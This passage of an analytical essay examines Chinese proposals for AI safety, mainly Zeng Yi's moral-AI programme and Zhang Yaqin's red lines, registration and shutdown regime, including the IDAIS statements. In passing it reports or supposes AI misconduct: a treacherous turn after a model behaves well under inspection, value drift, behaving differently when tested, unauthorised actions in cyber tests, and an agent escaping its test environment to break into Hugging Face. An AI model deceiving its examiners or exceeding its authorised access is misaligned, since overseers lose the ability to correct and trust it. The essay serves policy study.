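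This kind of empathy is also difficult to scale up. The agent uses its own experience to judge what another's position is like, which is reasonable when both live on the same grid and both suffer from being stuck. But a superintelligence that could copy itself might have very little experience that resembles human death.

### Slowing down

Zeng doesn't expect moral AI to arrive in time by itself, and he has repeatedly supported slowing AI development. When Wen Hui Bao asked why he had signed the 2023 pause letter, he said that large generative models could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks, and that companies were rushing to build them while few said how they would prevent harm. He thought a six-month pause was too short, but better than no preparation because it would allow some thought and some repairs.

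Zeng denied that the letter was anti-AI. In *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*, a June 2023 essay from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, he described both the letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, which he also signed, as ways to keep development steady and healthy. At the time, he thought near-term AI was the more pressing danger. A tool that doesn't understand what life and death are could make a fatal mistake without anyone noticing in time.

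By the February 2026 interview, his emphasis had moved to aligning superintelligence, which he called the real long-run challenge. He said ordinary security problems such as privacy leaks and disinformation were manageable through repeated cycles of attack, defence and evaluation. He described superintelligence as a life-like entity that would develop autonomous consciousness, and said many of its thoughts and actions would probably be incomprehensible to humans, "and therefore less controllable". He also said that developers should not lower safety guardrails to protect a model's abilities, and that it was better to slow down a bit than to risk something irreversible.

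It is uncertain whether Zeng signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin as Chinese signatories. A blog post, *Over 1,000 Public Figures Sign Petition* (2025), names the same two and quotes Zeng only as saying that nobody has solid evidence or a practical method for making superintelligence safe. The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), gives two conditions for lifting the ban: broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. If Zeng is right, the first condition is unmet. He is at least sympathetic to the call, though in the excerpts from the February interview he asks for rules, international coordination and a slower pace,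 without endorsing a ban.

Zeng also still argues for controlling AI. In July 2026, by then a professor at Renmin University, he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that "we must never forget our responsibility, which is to control AI", according to 观察者网's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026).

### If control fails

If BAAI is right that people cannot control a stronger AGI, good values would help a great deal, because Ashby's law matters much less when the system isn't inclined to make harmful moves. Zeng's programme is therefore a reasonable response to Huang's claim. The 2021 paper that Huang co-wrote also recommended giving AGI human values.

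Zeng does not say that good values would be sufficient. In the co-alignment paper, he and his colleagues write that there would be "no guarantee" of harmony, which would require both sides to succeed. They hope that a superintelligence that had helped shape the shared values would have good reasons to keep to them.

The proposal also requires people to keep control of the AI until they have installed the moral capacities, checked that they are real and corrected them if they aren't. If BAAI is right that nobody can predict when an AI will become too strong to correct, Zeng's early stage may end without warning.

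It is difficult to check whether an AI is moral because its moral behaviour may be imitation. Zeng agrees that this is true of today's models, and he proposes building a real self and inspecting the system with interpretable tools. But a system that understood its examiners could still make a treacherous turn, behaving well until it was able to act against them. The vat agent doesn't help solve this problem, because it behaves altruistically without understanding morality.

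Zeng's remedy would also make matters worse if AI developed a self but not empathy. The symbiosis principles recommend giving AI consciousness gradually, on the ground that a conscious AI with true understanding can make safer decisions. That is close to the autonomous consciousness that Liu and colleagues feared, and Zeng now associates it with less control.

A system's values may also drift as it rewrites itself. Zeng proposes both starting early and welcoming the change, with humans taking part in it. He acknowledges that a self-improving system might change its values, but he gives up a fixed standard for judging those changes. People would need a way to tell an AI that had outgrown human selfishness from one that had stopped caring about humans, and an AI that had stopped caring might claim to have outgrown selfishness.

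Zeng's proposal also raises the question of whose morality to teach. He draws on Confucian, Taoist and Buddhist ideals as well as Ubuntu, an African philosophy of interconnectedness. At Yenching Academy he complained that language models learn mostly from English and cannot represent local values. He wants every country to be able to build its own datasets. Local datasets might give China and Kenya chatbots that suit them, but would not settle which country's values should prevail in a single superintelligence whose decisions affected both.

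## Zhang Yaqin's proposal for red lines, registration and shutdown

Zhang Yaqin wants governments to know which powerful AI systems exist, agree on what none of them may do, and be able to shut down any system that does it. His proposal does not depend on making the systems themselves good.

### Why Zhang thinks there is still time

In the 2024 text on large models that Tsinghua AIR published, Zhang describes three kinds of risk. The mildest is false information, such as the imitations of Biden and Trump that had already appeared in the American election campaign. He worries more about models that operate machines or connect to living bodies, where a loss of control or a malicious user could do far more damage. He expects this risk to grow exponentially as finance, armies and decision-makers adopt the models. The most serious risk is to human survival, which he compares to nuclear weapons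 and pandemics.

Zhang still thinks people can steer AI because it is at an early stage and they have many ways to change its direction, provided they recognise the danger. He finds that some technologists think they should perfect the technology first and let governments regulate it afterwards. He rejects this approach because it may be too late by then.

He has since become more pessimistic about governments. In the editorial *抓住人工智能大机遇* ("Seize the great opportunity of AI"), Zhang (2025) raised the risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse from "low" to "medium" and wrote that the world's capacity to coordinate on AI risk was weakening. Most of the editorial is about AI's opportunities. A year later, in an interview published by NetEase (2026) as *任何时候都不能只看AI机会而忽视风险* ("Never look only at AI's opportunities and ignore the risks"), he warned against looking only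 at the opportunities.

### Register, draw the line, shut down

The mechanism also appears in an earlier joint statement, whose central proposals Zhang's 2024 text repeats almost word for word. The statement came from the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Zhang, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao convened near Oxford in October 2023. Russell's research centre at Berkeley, CHAI, published it in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

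First, anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain level of capability would have to register it, including open-source copies and versions that someone else has modified. Governments need to know that a model exists before they can order a safety test of it. The Oxford signatories also wanted governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits.

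Governments would then define red lines. Both during training and before release, developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators that their systems will not cross those lines.

If a system crosses a line anyway, its operators must immediately shut it down, along with all its copies. A model is a set of files, so deleting it from one computer leaves any copies running on others. The signatories asked for procedures that are safe as well as fast, which is sensible because suddenly switching off a model that helps run a hospital could hurt people. They wanted governments to build this shutdown capacity together and maintain it.

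Zhang's recommendations of June 2024 are broader and milder. Zhang (2024), in *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some views on the development of AI"), made five:

1. Sort models into tiers, with strict standards for risky uses such as medicine and driving.
2. Label AI-generated content as such, and tie every robot or software agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for it.
3. Spend at least 10% of investment in large models on studying their risks.
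4. Set red lines, including bans on self-replication and power seeking.
5. Coordinate internationally through joint laboratories, shared technical standards and a standing mechanism.

The paper doesn't mention compulsory registration or shutdown, but its second recommendation would help with both, because a regulator who wants a system shut down needs to know whom to contact. The 10% is also well below the one third of AI research budgets that Zhang had endorsed at Oxford. He doesn't explain the difference, but he may have thought companies were more likely to agree to 10%.

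### The Beijing red lines and Huang's signature

The Oxford signatories called for red lines without saying what they were. The second IDAIS meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, supplied five, which appear in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

| Red line | What no AI system may do |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself, or create a system of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and help |
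| Power seeking | Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm |
| Deception | Be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other lines |

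The ban on deception protects the other four, as the ban on misleading overseers does in Zeng's list. Most of the lines concern what a system could do, so a regulator can check them before anyone gets hurt. The ban on power seeking is harder to check because it covers only actions, and "unduly" leaves a lot to judgement. For example, an agent that rents extra computing time to finish a job gains a little power, and somebody has to decide whether that is too much.

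IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Huang, Zeng and Zhang as signatories. The chief executive of the AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, also signed. BAAI was a partner in the meeting, and the organisers' report, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), lists Huang among the participants. They presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to the organisers.

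Huang's signature is consistent with his view that people could not control a stronger AGI, since that view is a reason to set limits before one is built. The ban on autonomous self-improvement would block the runaway development that Huang and his co-authors feared in 2021. The red lines also cover particular abilities, so regulators could test for them without predicting when GAI will turn into AGI.

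The statement is more hopeful than BAAI's essay, though. Its signatories wrote that keeping AI behind the lines "is possible", if governance and technical methods improve together. Huang can accept this if he thinks people can restrain systems that are still weaker than humans. His position would then differ from Zhang's on whether the lines would hold. Shutdown works only if somebody notices that a system has crossed a line while it is still weak enough to switch off, so it would fail if a system went from harmless to uncontrollable between two tests.

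### From Venice to London

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, dealt with this problem. The signatories, including Zhang and Zeng, proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative analysis that could convince scientists the design is safe. They wanted this because testing gives only a rough understanding of a model and cannot guarantee that an advanced one is safe. The full text of their statement is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024).

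The faster abilities grow, the earlier the warning must come. Zhang's 2025 editorial gives a doubling time of seven months for the length of task that AI can handle. If a dangerous ability grew at that rate, a warning set at half the level of the red line would leave seven months to investigate and act, and one set at 80% would leave little more than two. Both figures assume smooth growth, but a developer who trains a much larger model in one go could pass the warning level and the red line together.

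The IDAIS statement signed in Shanghai in July 2025 took a more urgent tone. Its signatories wrote that some AI systems already have both the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' efforts at safety and control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that month's World AI Conference points out that earlier IDAIS statements had mostly placed such risks in the future. The signatories now wanted red lines that outsiders could verify, an international body to coordinate the checks, and research on systems that are safe by design. Zhang signed again, but Huang and Zeng are not listed as signatories.

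By the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, the focus had shifted from AI acting on its own to people misusing it. According to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), Zhang, Bengio, Yao and Russell signed the declaration. They expected groups with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and biological misuse to follow soon after. The declaration mentions loss of control only near the end, as one of the later risks for which the problems in cybersecurity should serve as a warning.

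The London text, printed in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), does not include red lines, registration or shutdown. Its signatories ask for capability thresholds that trigger testing and a delayed release, under a legal compact instead of voluntary promises. The omission may just reflect the meeting's topic. The World Economic Forum (2025) treats red lines as covering both harmful uses of AI by people and harmful conduct by AI itself, and the London meeting was almost entirely about harmful uses.

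Still, it reads like a partial retreat. In 2024 the scientists said no AI should be able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. In 2026 they wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and recommended identity checks for people who use the most dangerous AI systems.

### Who decides that a system has crossed

The Beijing signatories would require developers to show that their systems will not cross the red lines. National regulators would enforce the rules, and an international audit would check the regulators. China already has parts of this system. It requires companies to file their algorithms, undergo safety assessments and label AI content, according to Lan and He (2026), in *AI风险防范与治理* ("Preventing and governing AI risks"). Filing falls far short of a register of every powerful model and its copies, but it gives officials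 something to build on.

Outside testers can also measure some of the relevant abilities. In 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. Concordia AI reports that an accompanying study checked 18 leading models against them. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unauthorised actions during controlled cyber tests. The actions caused no known harm. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) cites the British result as a sign that such systems are hard to control. The result also shows that testers can catch at least some misconduct before release.

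It is much less clear who would turn such a finding into a ruling. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman and a signatory of the Beijing statement, told Yicai (2026), in *专访张宏江* ("Interview with Zhang Hongjiang"), that he feared AI had already crossed some of the lines. The damage bothered him less than the fact that nobody had designed the model to do harm.

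He may be right, but the wording of the red lines doesn't settle the question. The ban on cyberattacks concerns systems that could cause serious losses by themselves. A break-in that does little damage shows part of that ability, so a strict regulator might order a shutdown while a lenient one might ask for more tests. When the interview appeared, two and a half years after the Beijing meeting, Zhang Hongjiang was still calling for the world to start building a transnational oversight system.

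### Open models

A company can feasibly shut down every copy of a model it keeps on its own servers, but this is close to impossible once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download. The London signatories call such releases "irreversible", and add that safeguards on open models are fragile and users routinely get round them.

This is a large gap in Zhang's proposal, particularly for China. In the summer of 2026, a Chinese developer released Kimi K3 for anyone to download. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) describes it as the largest open-source model in the world, with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reports Chinese developers' argument that openness also helps defenders, because security teams can inspect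 and adapt the models. Zhang expects about 80% of the industry to be open source and considers this indispensable to innovation. He has not explained how a regulator would recall a model from people who downloaded it without registering.

The largest models are a little easier to track because of their size. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary computer. Most people who want to run it well will need a data centre, so the monitoring that the Oxford signatories proposed could find many of the copies. That monitoring would be much less useful against smaller models derived from Kimi K3.

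The better chance to act is before release. The London signatories consider delays especially important for open models and recommend removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. They expect this filtering to slow the spread of dangerous abilities, but say it is not a lasting solution on its own. A red line for open models therefore has to be set lower, at a level regulators could accept even if the model can never be recalled.

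### Whether rival states would comply

A country that shuts down its best model may hand the lead to a rival. Zhang Hongjiang accepts that when one country stops, another will catch up, and he doesn't expect individual countries or companies to restrain themselves. A government can evidently take the danger seriously without slowing down. In September 2026 China's minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime, yet Beijing rejected American calls to slow down (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

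The two countries also distrust each other's tests. Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua, writes that Beijing thinks an evaluation system built around closed American models serves the companies that make them. Washington gets little reassurance from a Chinese safety pledge it cannot check.

Dong answers that Cold War rivals practiced arms control without trusting each other, using seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections to check compliance. For AI, she proposes tests that third parties can repeat, and tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Cryptography could let a developer prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data. In Venice, the IDAIS scientists had also suggested building verification into AI chips. These methods would make cheating harder and more expensive, which may be enough for a government that would comply if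 it could see its rival complying.

Zhang Hongjiang points out two limits to the comparison with nuclear weapons. AI models are software and don't leave the physical traces that nuclear tests and facilities do, and many competing companies build frontier AI, whereas states do most nuclear research. Dong adds that models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test, so inspectors would have to keep checking them and both sides would have to design the checks together.

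The Beijing signatories also wanted countries whose rules fell short of the global standard to lose access to global markets, as an incentive to comply. That could work on a small country that depends on foreign customers, but it is a weaker threat between China and the United States, whose companies already face restrictions in each other's markets.

In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI after two years without formal talks. Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should advance AI safety together"), doubts that talks can end the rivalry but thinks they can build technical confidence and help keep competition from causing a crisis. Zeng also wants outside enforcement. He told People's Daily (2026) that the world needs an efficient international body with the power to act.

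Even without such an agreement, a government can require registration at home, whatever its rivals do. The Beijing signatories asked for it to begin "immediately".
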